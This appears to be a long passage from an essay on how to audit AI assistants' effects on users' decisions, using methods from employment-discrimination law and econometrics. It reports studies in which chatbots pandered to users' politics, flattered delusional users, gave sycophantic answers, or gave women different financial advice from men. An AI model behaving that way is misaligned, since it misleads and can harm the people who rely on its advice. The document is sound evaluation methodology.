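*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT and xAI's Grok respond to people with different politics. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played five kinds of user, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive. Each persona discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. The researchers ran each combination of persona and tone 100 times. The personas never stated their ideology, so the assistants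 had to infer it from the conversation.

*AI Pandering* reports that the assistants moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same factual claims. The effect appeared early in conversations and was strongest with extreme and confrontational personas. Some replies encouraged users to act on their views in the real world.

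This was not a strict matched-pair test, because the personas made different arguments. The right-wing activist argued that elections are vulnerable to manipulation, while the mainstream liberal argued that they are overwhelmingly secure. An assistant that followed the evidence would not agree equally with both. Bisbee and colleagues also instructed the personas to persuade the assistant, which most people asking about vaccines are not trying to do. The 60–90% figure may therefore include some reasonable responses to argument as well as pandering. Confidence in identical claims is better evidence, although the preceding conversations still differed.

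Even a perfect matched-pair test would show only that an assistant treats people differently. Bisbee and colleagues used simulated users, who don't actually vote or decide whether to get vaccinated, so their audit cannot show whether pandering changes what people do. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment showed that slanted advice does not necessarily make people's decisions diverge.

### From different advice to different wealth

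An audit can connect advice with its consequences by simulating what would happen to people who followed it. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write messages seeking financial advice from an AI (*AI Financial Advice*, 2026). Each person described their finances, then asked how much to spend and how to invest. The researchers kept 952 responses after removing those that were too vague or looked AI-generated.

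They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 onwards, using a life-cycle model, which economists use to study saving and spending over a lifetime. Each simulated year had the following steps:

1. The simulation picked a message at random from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures in it with the simulated person's own.
2. GPT-5.2 answered the message in 200 words or fewer.
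3. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converted the answer into dollar amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. The simulated person did exactly that. The model then drew the year's pay changes, job losses and investment returns, which determined the person's finances for the following year.

To compare groups, Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the simulation using messages from only one group at a time. They kept job losses and market returns the same for each group, so any difference in wealth had to come from the messages and the advice they prompted.

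Women's messages led to 4.1% less wealth at age 60 than men's. The gap was also 4.1% between people who got at least one financial-literacy question wrong and those who got them all right. It was 5.7% between people who had not recently used AI for financial advice and those who had. The gender gap arose mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended that women keep an average of 2.9 percentage points less of their money in shares. It recommended almost the same amount of saving to both sexes. People who had not recently used AI for financial advice, by contrast, got advice that led them to save less.

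### What people ask and who they say they are

The assistant could have given women different advice because they wrote different messages, or because it treated women differently. To separate these explanations, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of messages that did not reveal the writer's sex and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at the beginning. They then estimated:

Y = β_D × FemaleAuthor + β_S × FemaleLabel + δ + ε

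Y is the recommended change in the share of wealth held in diversified stock funds. FemaleAuthor is 1 if a woman wrote the message, FemaleLabel is 1 if the message carries the female label, δ adjusts for age, income and employment status, and ε covers everything else. The coefficient β_D captures the effect of what women write, and β_S captures the effect of the label alone. The estimates imply these differences, in percentage points, from a man's message with a male label:

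| | Labelled "I am a man" | Labelled "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a man | 0 | −0.54 |
| Written by a woman | −0.96 | −1.50 |

About two-thirds of the 1.50-point gap therefore comes from what people ask, and one-third from the label alone. This split applies to a single year's advice, not to the 4.1% gap in wealth, which came from messages without added labels.

Men mentioned stocks and investment strategies more often in their messages, while women mentioned debt and safe places to keep money more often. An assistant that only responds to the topics a user raises will give the two groups different advice, even if it ignores their sex. When Choukhmane and colleagues replaced people's own messages with a detailed, structured request, the assistant's advice did more to help people maintain their spending after losing a job. An assistant could collect some of that detail by asking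 follow-up questions.

Adding "I am Black", "I am Asian" or "I am white" had no detectable effect on the recommendations. Choukhmane and colleagues caution that developers' safeguards are most likely to catch explicit statements like these, and that names or dialect might still have an effect. An auditor could test whether names do by using them to signal race, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did.

Effects this small are easy to miss. When the researchers sent the same message through the whole process five times, the recommended share of wealth in stocks typically varied by 6.5 points, about 12 times the 0.54-point effect of the female label. An auditor using a single message would need roughly 1,160 replies to each version for a difference of that size to reach two standard errors.

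### What the simulation leaves out

Choukhmane and colleagues assume that people follow the advice exactly every year, so the wealth gaps measure the effect of following the advice rather than receiving it. If real users moved only a fifth of the way towards the recommendation, a 1.5-point gap in the advice would produce a 0.3-point gap in what they did. The gap could be wider if men were more willing than women to act on advice to buy shares. An auditor could measure how far each group moves towards the recommendation in a randomized trial and use those figures in the simulation instead of assuming full compliance.

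Men and women might both end up wealthier with the assistant than without it, even as a gap opened between them. A third of the survey respondents owned no shares, and following the advice every year would bring almost everyone into the stock market.

For the job-leaving case, an auditor could collect messages from people considering resigning, randomly vary the stated leaning, and classify each reply as favouring leaving or staying. A simulation would then apply realistic rates of business survival and re-employment. The hardest step would be removing the writer's real leaning from the message, because someone asking whether to quit usually gives some sign of what they hope to hear, whereas most people in the financial survey never mentioned their sex.

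### Becker's success-rate test

A success-rate test compares how approved cases from different groups turn out, to see whether approval was easier for one group. The economist Gary Becker proposed this approach for mortgage lending. If a bank demands more of Black applicants than of white ones, it will reject some Black applicants it would have accepted if they were white. The Black borrowers it does accept should then repay at a higher rate than the white borrowers. In hiring, if the employees from one group perform worse than the rest, the employer may have held them to a lower standard.

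The test is attractive because the auditor does not need to know everything the bank or employer knew about each applicant. The auditor needs only the later results of the applicants who were accepted, which are often easier to obtain than a complete record of why each one was accepted.

Endorsing a user's plan is an assistant's equivalent of approval. Before users receive advice, the auditor records whether they are attached to their plan or neutral about it. The auditor then follows the plans that the assistant endorsed and the users carried out. Suppose 60% of neutral users' businesses survive for two years, but only 45% of attached users' businesses do. The assistant would then seem to have accepted weaker plans from people who wanted its approval.

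A matched-pair test could show that the assistant is more encouraging to users who are attached to their plans, but the extra encouragement might be justified if those users know something favourable that they left out of their messages. The success-rate test checks this against real results. If their attachment reflected good private information, their endorsed plans should not fail more often than those of other users.

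### How a fair assistant can fail the test

Unfortunately, the test can give the wrong answer even with perfect data. Suppose an assistant endorses every plan with at least a 50% chance of success, whoever proposes it, and that the two groups bring it different plans:

| Users | Plans they bring | Plans endorsed | Success rate of endorsed plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 100 with a 90% chance, 100 with a 30% chance | The 100 with a 90% chance | 90% |
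| Attached | 100 with a 60% chance, 100 with a 30% chance | The 100 with a 60% chance | 60% |

The assistant applied the same standard to all users, and the 30-point difference in success rates comes entirely from their plans. But the success-rate test would suggest that the assistant was far too lenient with attached users.

Economists call this the inframarginality problem. A double standard changes the decision in marginal cases, which are close to the bar. A group's average success rate also includes inframarginal cases, which clear the bar easily and would be approved under either standard. If one group has more of these, its average will be higher even when the bar is the same.

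The same problem can hide real favouritism. Suppose the assistant lowers its bar to 35% for attached users but keeps it at 50% for neutral ones. Attached users bring 80 plans with a 90% chance of success and 20 with a 40% chance, and the assistant endorses them all. Their success rate is:

(80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.4) / 100 = 80%

Neutral users bring 100 plans with an 80% chance of success and 20 with a 40% chance. The assistant endorses only the first 100, so the success rate of neutral users' endorsed plans is also 80%. The test shows no difference between the groups, although the assistant endorses 20 poor plans from attached users and rejects equally poor ones from neutral users.

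People who are attached to a plan may work harder at it, so their businesses may do better than equally promising ones run by neutral users. This could also hide a lower standard for endorsing attached users' plans.

### Finding the borderline plans

To avoid the inframarginality problem, the auditor needs to compare plans that the assistant only just endorsed. Asking the assistant for each plan's chance of success may not reliably identify them, because a sycophantic assistant may inflate that figure for attached users. Independent experts could estimate the chances instead, without seeing the user's leaning or the assistant's reply. The auditor could then check whether the assistant endorsed equally promising plans at the same rate in both groups. This would catch the double standard in the second example if the experts could tell good plans from bad ones.

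Some users go ahead with plans that the assistant advised against, and the results of those plans would also help. If neutral users' rejected plans succeeded more often than attached users' weakest endorsed plans, the assistant probably held neutral users to a higher standard. However, people who ignore discouraging advice may have good reasons that they did not share, so their plans may succeed more often than rejected plans in general would.

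An auditor can also use an assistant's randomness to find borderline plans. A bank makes one decision on each application, but an auditor can send the same message to an assistant 100 times. If the assistant endorses a plan in about half of its replies, the plan is close to the assistant's bar. The auditor can then compare how often the two groups' borderline plans actually succeed. In the first example, with a common bar of 50%, borderline plans from both groups would succeed about half the time. If the bar were 35% for attached users, their borderline plans would succeed about 35% of the time.

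The auditor could also combine the two methods by resending each user's message without the signs that the user favors the plan. The assistant would endorse some plans only when the user sounded attached to them. If most of those plans failed when users carried them out, while neutral users' borderline plans mostly succeeded, that would be good evidence that the assistant had lowered its standards to please people. The auditor should resend the messages soon after the original conversations, because the developer may have withdrawn that version of the assistant by the time the plans' outcomes are known.

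This approach needs a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 40%, the auditor needs about 385 borderline plans from each group. If one endorsed plan in ten is borderline, the auditor must follow nearly 4,000 endorsed plans in each group until they succeed or fail.

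## Separating the assistant's effect from everything else

In the invented trial of job-leaving advice, a lottery determined who got the assistant, so the two groups were otherwise alike. Real users choose whether to ask, how often to return and when to stop. If the reasons for those choices also affect what people do about their jobs, an auditor can mistake the effect of those reasons for the effect of the assistant, a problem called confounding.

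### Who asks for advice

People in trouble seek advice more than people who are content. Suppose 60% of an assistant's users have a miserable job, compared with 30% of non-users. Half of all people in miserable jobs resign within a year, as do 10% of everyone else, whatever advice they get. The resignation rates are then:

Users: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%

Non-users: 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%

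The assistant has not changed any decisions, yet its users resign 12 percentage points more often. Confounding can also hide a real effect. If people with money worries ask the assistant for advice more often and resign less often, their presence among its users could offset an increase in resignations caused by the assistant.

Other users have already decided and want approval. A woman who has drafted a resignation letter might ask whether leaving is a good idea, read an encouraging reply and hand in the letter the next morning. The advice came before she resigned but after she had decided to. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression and Advanced Statistical Models* (2025), a chapter in a manual for US judges, warns that there is generally no direct statistical test for which of two things caused the other. An auditor can reduce the problem by recording people's leanings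 every few weeks rather than only once.

Heavy users also differ from light users. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. Those who chose the AI expected a human listener to be much more judgemental than an AI, while those who chose the human expected no difference. If heavy users of an assistant avoid telling friends about their plans because they expect to be judged, their friends will raise fewer objections, whatever the assistant writes.

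### A model that changes during the study

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another language model played the user in 20-turn conversations that began from 14 prompts on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies. Graders scored positive behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and negative ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

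Kirgis and colleagues ran some of their conversations through the API, the channel that software uses to send requests to a model. They ran these in early October 2025 and compared them with mid-August tests of the same API endpoint from an earlier benchmark, SpiralBench. In August, GPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In October, positive behaviour exceeded negative by a similar factor, although the endpoint's name had not changed.

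The comparison uses only 14 conversations per date, and the August tests were a separate run. But GPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, so a difference in testing procedure probably does not explain the reversal.

An auditor who followed GPT-5's users from August to December could have averaged the effects of two nearly opposite assistants and found nothing. Recording the model's name would not have revealed the problem. The auditor should save the replies and send the assistant the same test messages every day, so that a sudden change in its answers is easy to date.

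The auditor should send those messages through the product that people use. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as on ChatGPT's website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often.

### Drop-out in a study of Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Of the 1,182 US adults who answered the first survey, 439 (37%) answered the second, on average a year later.

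People whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average had about 37% lower odds of returning for the second survey, and people whose well-being was one standard deviation higher than average had about 27% lower odds. Comparing everyone in the first survey with everyone in the second would therefore tend to show well-being falling, even if nobody's had changed.

Zhang and colleagues adjusted for drop-out with a method named after the economist James Heckman. They first estimated each person's chance of returning from the first survey and the number of tasks the person had successfully completed on Prolific, the recruitment site. They then added a term to each analysis that is larger for people who returned despite a low estimated chance. If these people have unusual outcomes, the term should account for the difference.

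The method is most reliable when something affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The number of completed tasks strongly predicted who returned, but people who do many online tasks may also spend more time alone. About 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific by the follow-up. Some may have left because of life changes that the first survey could not have recorded, such as finding a full-time job.

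Among people who started with similar well-being, those more engaged with chatbots at the second survey felt slightly worse and spent less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. To estimate how much this displacement might lower well-being, they multiplied two associations. One standard deviation more intense use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time in company, and one standard deviation more time in company was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. The product is a fall in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations, which is statistically significant but very small.

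The design supports the claim that heavy chatbot use tends to persist and goes with lower well-being. It can't show that chatbots displaced time with people, because the researchers measured that time only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use and final well-being. Someone whose partner left in the eighth month might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, which would produce the same pattern. Earlier use, measured in the first survey, had no significant direct association with later well-being once the researchers accounted for later use.

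Everyone in the study was already using Character.AI at the start, so the researchers could not compare them with people who had never used it. They also had no access to the platform's internal changes, so they could not tell whether the chatbots behaved differently by the second survey. Measuring time spent with other people from the start and adding a third survey would help show which change came first.

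### Regression and missing variables

Employment experts usually deal with confounding by multiple regression, which compares people after adjusting for measured differences between them. In a case about women's pay, an expert might estimate:

Salary = a + b × Woman + c × Experience + d × Education + ε

Woman is 1 for women and 0 for men, ε again covers everything else, and b is the average pay gap between women and men with the same experience and education. To audit an assistant, the auditor would replace salary with whether the person resigned, "Woman" with whether the person used the assistant, and experience and education with variables such as savings and job satisfaction. In the example of miserable jobs, adjusting for the kind of job would reduce the 12-point gap to zero.

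If the auditor leaves that variable out, the error is its effect on resignations multiplied by how much it differs between the groups:

40 points × (0.6 − 0.3) = 12 points

A missing variable therefore biases the result only if it both affects the outcome and differs between users and non-users.

No auditor can measure every such variable, and US courts do not require it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986) concerned the North Carolina Agricultural Extension Service, which had separate white and Black branches until they merged in 1965. Some pay gaps between white and Black employees remained afterward. The employees' regression included race, education, length of service and job title, but an appeals court rejected it because it left out other factors, such as pay rises that varied by county.

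The Supreme Court held that this was a mistake. A missing variable will normally affect an analysis's "probativeness, not its admissibility", so it can weaken the evidence but is not usually a reason to ignore it. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to weigh all the evidence, and did not itself decide whether the Service had discriminated. Bloomberg Law's *US Supreme Court Again Strikes Down a Regression Model* notes that the Court also warned in a footnote that some regressions are too incomplete to admit. Most lower courts largely ignored the warning.

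In a later case, a federal appeals court required an employer who complained about missing variables to show that including them would shrink the pay gap. Likewise, a developer that dismisses an audit for leaving out savings should have to show that users and non-users have different savings and that savings affect resignations. But *Bazemore* settles only whether a court should consider a regression. The regression's answer can still be wrong, as in the example above, where one missing variable produced the entire gap.

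Sometimes an auditor can't measure a variable but knows which way omitting it biases the result. The National Academies give the example of a firm whose women are more skilled than its men on average. A regression that omits skill will then understate discrimination against women. Similarly, if an assistant's users have more savings than other people, and savings make resigning easier, a finding that users resign less often is stronger evidence of the assistant's effect than it looks.

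### Controlling for too much

Adding variables can also hide a real effect. A firm might have 100 men and 100 women who are equally qualified, but promote 50 of the men and only 20 of the women to a senior grade. Senior staff earn $100,000 and junior staff $60,000, whatever their sex, so men earn $80,000 on average and women $68,000. A regression that controls for grade shows no pay gap, because it compares senior women with senior men and junior women with junior men. The firm discriminates in promotions, and controlling for grade hides the resulting difference in pay.

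Lawyers call such a variable tainted. In standards published in the Federal Register (2006) and withdrawn in 2013, the US office that oversees federal contractors planned to check whether discrimination had tainted the factors employers used to explain pay, and to leave out any that failed. Controlling for grade can still be proper if the grades were awarded fairly. In one case about women on a university's faculty, a court accepted academic rank as a control because the university had shown that it did not discriminate in assigning ranks.

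For an assistant, the equivalent mistake is to control for the user's confidence after the advice. Suppose a lottery gives half of a group the assistant, which raises the share of people who feel confident about leaving from 40% to 60%. Confident people resign 70% of the time and others 30%, with or without the assistant:

With the assistant: 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%

Without it: 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%

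The assistant has raised the resignation rate by 8 percentage points. An auditor who compares confident users only with confident non-users will find that 70% of each group resigned and conclude that the assistant had no effect.

Controlling for the quality of a business plan after the advice has the same problem, and can also create a false effect. If the assistant improves most weak plans, the users whose plans are still weak afterwards will have unusually poor ideas. Comparing them with non-users who have weak plans would make the assistant look harmful. The auditor should adjust only for things measured before the first conversation, and use later measurements to study how the effect came about.

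### Randomised holdouts

A regression can adjust only for what the auditor has measured. A randomised holdout avoids this limit. The developer gives a randomly chosen set of users a different version of the assistant, or no assistant, and their outcomes serve as the baseline. Random assignment balances the groups on average, including on factors nobody measured.

A holdout still depends on a few assumptions. People in the holdout must not get the other version through a second account or a friend. The advice one person receives must not affect another person's outcome, as it would if the assistant persuaded 50 people in one town to open cafés. The auditor must also follow both groups equally well and compare people by the group they were assigned to, including those who ignored their assignment.

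In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind at Google DeepMind, though with recruited volunteers rather than users of a live product. They had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. One group's model retained nothing between sessions, another's was personalised using earlier conversations, and the third's was personalised using a questionnaire.

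Akbulut and colleagues found that repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the AI seemed to participants more than personalisation did. If everyone had used a personalised model, comparing the first day with the last would have overstated the effect of personalisation, because changes also occurred without it. The study excluded people who missed a session, so the results describe people willing to come back every day.

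### Assigned and chosen use

Assigning people to an assistant in an experiment may have different effects from letting them choose one. Shi and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 944 people in the final analysis. Participants first chose an AI or a human stranger as a partner. The researchers then assigned partners at random for a five-minute conversation, so some people got their choice and others did not.

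Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it rated their conversations better than those who got a human, but the AI had no clear advantage among people who had chosen a human. An average over everyone would have hidden this difference. A language model graded the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen the AI, so the difference probably came from how people experienced the replies.

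Preferences for the future changed in both groups. After the conversation, 70.1% of people who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which they assigned the topic rather than the partner. Everyone used ChatGPT daily, with one group discussing personal matters, another impersonal matters and a third anything they liked. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose by 11.6 percentage points in the personal group and fell by 1.2 points in the impersonal group. It rose by 9.5 points in the group that picked their own topics. Only about a tenth of that group's conversations were about emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group. Conversations that people start for themselves may therefore have more influence, but the trial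 did not test this directly.

Drop-out could also have affected the trial. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981, after excluding, among others, those who missed tasks or used the chatbot too little. At the start, 31.6% of the personal group already preferred an AI for personal issues, compared with 20.2% of the impersonal group. If the groups were about the same size, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. It may have arisen because people who disliked confiding in an AI were more likely to leave the personal group. The researchers adjusted for initial preferences, which reduces this problem but does not remove other differences between those who stayed and those who left.

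An audit of job-leaving advice could copy the two shorter experiments by asking people whether they want to consult the assistant and then assigning them at random. This would give separate estimates for people who want the advice and people who do not.

### Random encouragement

An auditor who can't control who uses an assistant may still be able to influence it. In an encouragement design, the auditor invites a random half of a group to use the assistant, or pays a random half to avoid it for a month. The auditor compares everyone invited with everyone not invited, then divides by the change in use:

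effect of use = difference in outcomes ÷ difference in use

Suppose 60% of people invited to use the assistant do so, compared with 40% of those not invited, and 31% of the invited group resign, compared with 30% of the other group. The invitation raises use by 20 percentage points and resignations by 1 point, so the estimated effect of using the assistant is 1 ÷ 0.20, or 5 percentage points, among people whose use the invitation changed. To study divergence, the auditor would estimate this effect separately for people inclined to leave and people inclined to stay.

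Economists call the invitation an instrumental variable. The National Academies describe a study that used the assignment of bail judges as one. Chance usually determines which judge sets a defendant's bail, and some judges release more people than others, so getting a lenient judge works like a random push towards release. The researchers used this to estimate how detention before trial affects people's later employment.

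The design requires the invitation to affect decisions only by changing use. An email asking "Thinking of leaving your job?" would fail because it might prompt people to resign without opening the assistant. The invitation also must not drive away anyone who would otherwise have used the assistant. Even when both assumptions hold, the result applies only to people who use the assistant because they were invited, not those who would use it regardless or never use it.

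### Staggered release

Developers often release a new version to some places or customers before others. An auditor can compare the change in the early group with the change over the same period in the group still waiting, a method called difference-in-differences. If the gap between people inclined to leave and people inclined to stay grows from 40 to 46 points in the early group and from 40 to 42 in the waiting group, the estimated effect is 6 − 2 = 4 points.

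The main assumption is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new version. It could fail if, for example, a large employer closed in one of the early regions. The auditor can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier months, and a developer can make the assumption much more plausible by choosing the order of release at random. The API tests similarly compared GPT-5, which changed between August and October, with an unchanged GPT-4o, though they measured the models' behaviour rather than users' decisions.

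Developers often release updates too quickly for this method. OpenAI rolled out its sycophantic GPT-4o update over two days, which left almost no time to compare people who had it with people still waiting. A large number of users can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. If a developer releases a version to ten regions at different times, the standard error has to reflect the small number of regions, even when each has a million users.

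### Rollbacks and outages

A rollback or an outage changes the assistant for everyone at once, so the auditor can compare decisions before and after the change but has no unaffected group for comparison. This is the weakest of the four designs because the auditor has to assume that nothing else affecting decisions changed at the same time and that the same kinds of people were asking before and after.

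The GPT-4o rollback is difficult to use for measuring an assistant's effect on resignations, because the update was in general use for only a few days and people take months to decide whether to resign. OpenAI also explained publicly what had gone wrong, which may have made users more sceptical of the restored version. An outage may only delay a question, since someone who can't reach an assistant on Monday can ask on Tuesday. Both events are more useful for studying decisions that people make within hours, such as whether to send an angry message.

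### How many users an audit needs

To find out whether a version of an assistant widens the gap between people inclined to leave and people inclined to stay, a holdout needs four cells, one for each leaning with each version. The number of people in each cell is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [sum of p(1 − p) over the four cells] ÷ d²

Here d is the change the auditor wants to be able to detect and p is the share of people in a cell who resign. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d, which statisticians call 80% power. The sum is largest, at 1, when half the people in every cell resign. For a 3-point change:

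n = 7.84 × 1 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 8,700

With the resignation rates from the invented trial (60%, 20%, 70% and 15%), the number falls to about 6,400. Adjusting for factors measured before users get the advice can reduce it further, because better predictions of who will resign leave less unexplained variation.

A study that randomizes invitations to use the assistant needs many more participants than one that randomizes use itself. If an invitation changes use for only one person in five, a 3-point effect of using the assistant becomes a 0.6-point difference between invited and uninvited people. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so it becomes 25 times as large.

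| Design | People in each cell | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout in which everyone follows the assignment | 8,700 | 35,000 |
| The same holdout, if only 37% complete the follow-up | 23,500 | 94,000 |
| Encouragement that changes use for one person in two | 35,000 | 140,000 |
| Encouragement that changes use for one person in five | 218,000 | 872,000 |

The second row uses the return rate from the Character.AI study. Recruiting more people makes up for the lost precision but does not correct any bias from drop-out. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could easily send 436,000 invitations, but getting consent from 872,000 people and learning whether each resigned would be much harder.

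### Leaving users on a version suspected of harm

Detecting a 3-point widening with a holdout requires putting about 17,400 people on the suspected version. If the widening is real and comes equally from both camps, at least 260 of those people will make a different decision because of that version.

Randomly assigning users to different versions is easiest to defend when nobody knows which version is better. If a developer has an untested correction, it can give the correction to a random half of users first, while the rest keep the version they would have had anyway. Random assignment is much harder to defend when the developer already has good evidence of harm and a safer version to return to, as OpenAI had with GPT-4o. Keeping a random group on the flattering version would have shown how it affected people's decisions, but OpenAI would have been knowingly giving that group worse advice.

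If a trial goes ahead, an independent board should examine the results at fixed times and be able to stop it. Each extra look adds a chance of a false alarm, so the board needs a stricter threshold for early results than for final ones. The auditor should also keep people who show signs of delusion or suicidal thinking out of the group exposed to the suspected harm.

Akbulut and colleagues faced a small version of this problem. In a pilot with 119 people, they noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so they changed its instructions for every group before the main trial. After the trial, they told all participants which version they had used and let them delete their data. Changing the instructions protected the participants, but the trial could then not measure how the escalation would have affected them.

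## What employment audits have missed

An audit can be statistically sound and still leave out the people or decisions where the harm occurs. Employment audits have had such gaps in coverage, in addition to the problems of evenly spread harm, small samples, tainted controls and inframarginality. An audit of an AI assistant could have the same gaps.

### A fair total with an unfair step

In *Connecticut v. Teal*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1982, a state agency had required candidates for permanent supervisor posts to pass a written exam. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of the 259 white candidates (80%). The impact ratio was 0.68, which fails the four-fifths rule. Four Black employees who had failed the exam sued. About a month before the trial, the state promoted some of those who had passed, using what an appeals court described as an affirmative-action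 programme. It promoted 22.9% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of all the white ones.

These percentages correspond to 11 Black and 35 white candidates. Among those who passed the exam, the state therefore promoted 42% of Black candidates (11 of 26) and 17% of white candidates (35 of 206), a ratio of 2.49. Multiplying the ratios of the two steps gives the ratio for the whole process:

0.681 × 2.490 ≈ 1.70

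The state argued that this favourable total was a complete defence. The Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII protects individual employees, so promoting other Black candidates did not defeat the claims of those the exam had shut out. The state could still try to show that the exam measured skills the job required. Justice Powell objected in dissent that disparate impact is a claim about groups. He thought the employees could not use group figures to challenge the exam and then reject them for the whole process. He also feared that employers would drop their tests or resort to quotas.

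Powell's first objection is weaker in an audit of advice, because good advice to one user does not compensate another for bad advice. Suppose 1,000 confident and 1,000 hesitant users ask an assistant whether starting a business is worth considering. It encourages 500 of the confident users but only 250 of the hesitant ones. The encouraged users then ask whether to resign, and 200 in each group resign. The resignation rate is 20% in both groups, but the assistant may have discouraged hesitant users with good plans and then pushed too many other hesitant users into leaving their jobs. To detect this, the auditor should calculate rates at each point where advice can stop or redirect a plan, as well as for the whole process.

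### Opposite effects in Kenya

Effects can also cancel out across people. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. About half of the owners, chosen at random, received a GPT-4 business adviser that answered questions through WhatsApp, and the others received a business training guide. Only one of the 640 owners mentioned the guide when describing changes to their business, so the comparison group was close to a group with no advice.

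The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. But among owners whose businesses had performed below the median before the trial, those with the assistant did nearly 10% worse than those without it. Among owners above the median, the assistant may have improved performance by more than 15%. The evidence from Otis and colleagues is stronger for the loss than for the gain, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.09 after a correction for testing several effects.

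An auditor who read only the assistant's answers would probably have missed this harm. Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, and the average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions. In an exploratory analysis, Otis and colleagues found that weaker owners were more likely to act on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, while stronger owners chose suggestions that suited their businesses. The researchers' examples in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) include a cybercafé owner who began renting out gaming accessories.

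Otis and colleagues found the split because they had planned to compare owners by their earlier performance. An auditor who doesn't know which trait matters can start by comparing the spread of outcomes with and without the assistant. During the Kenyan trial, average monthly profit was almost the same with the assistant (25,987 shillings) as without it (25,699 shillings). But the standard deviation was 22% larger in the group with the assistant, up from 3% before the trial. A few very profitable businesses could produce such a difference, so it is only a reason to look for opposite effects. The method also works only for outcomes that vary by degree, such as income, because the spread of a yes-or-no outcome like resigning depends entirely on the average.

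OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the trial ended that November, so the trial's percentages are a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026. Newer assistants may make fewer bad suggestions, or ask more about a business before suggesting anything. But users would still have to choose which suggestions to follow, and some would choose better than others.

### People who never applied

Selection rates count only people who apply. If an employer is known to reject Black drivers, it might receive 100 applications from white drivers and two from Black drivers. If it accepted half of each group, its impact ratio would be 1.0, even though its reputation had kept many Black drivers from applying.

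In *Teamsters*, the government avoided this problem by comparing the trucking company's long-distance drivers with its other employees and with local populations. In Atlanta, Black people made up 22% of the metropolitan area's population and 51% of the city's, but all 57 of the company's long-distance drivers there were white. The company argued that employees who had never applied for long-distance jobs had suffered no injury. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that if an employer put up a sign reading "Whites Only", the victims would include people who read it and left. An employer can also send that message through its consistent treatment of applicants.

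But the Court refused to presume that every qualified employee who had not applied was a victim. Each had to show that he would have applied if the company had not discriminated. Long-distance drivers usually earned more, but they spent long periods away from home, and many white city drivers seemed content to stay in their jobs.

In 1971, 62% of the company's white drivers held long-distance jobs, compared with 13 of its 180 Black and Spanish-surnamed drivers. At the white rate, about 111 of the 180 would have held those jobs, about 98 more than did. This rough estimate assumes that both groups had similar preferences and qualifications, and it doesn't show which drivers lost out.

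An assistant's records can leave out people who stopped using it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people stop after the assistant questions their plans to resign, and half of them resign anyway. Of the 700 who keep using it, 30% resign. An auditor who studies only current users will report a resignation rate of 30%, but the rate for all 1,000 is (150 + 210) / 1,000, or 36%. The auditor should therefore list the participants before they first use the assistant and follow all of them, even if they stop using it. Some would have stopped whatever the assistant wrote, so the share of people who stop using a different version can serve as a baseline.

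Other users keep using the assistant but stop asking anyone else for advice. The auditor has their conversations with the assistant but no record of the objections a friend would have raised. Taking the assistant away for a month would not reveal this harm if they had already lost the habit of talking to friends, because they would still decide alone. A better comparison is with similar people who never had the assistant. The auditor should ask both groups at regular intervals whom they consulted about their decisions. This concern is realistic because a sycophantic assistant weakened people's preference for advice from friends and family in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

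### After the callback

Résumé experiments usually end when an employer replies, so they can't measure discrimination in pay, promotion or dismissal.

Small gaps at several stages can add up to a large one. Kline and colleagues found an impact ratio of about 0.92 for first contact. If the ratios for interviews, job offers and keeping the job for a year were also 0.92, the ratio for the whole process would be:

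0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 0.72

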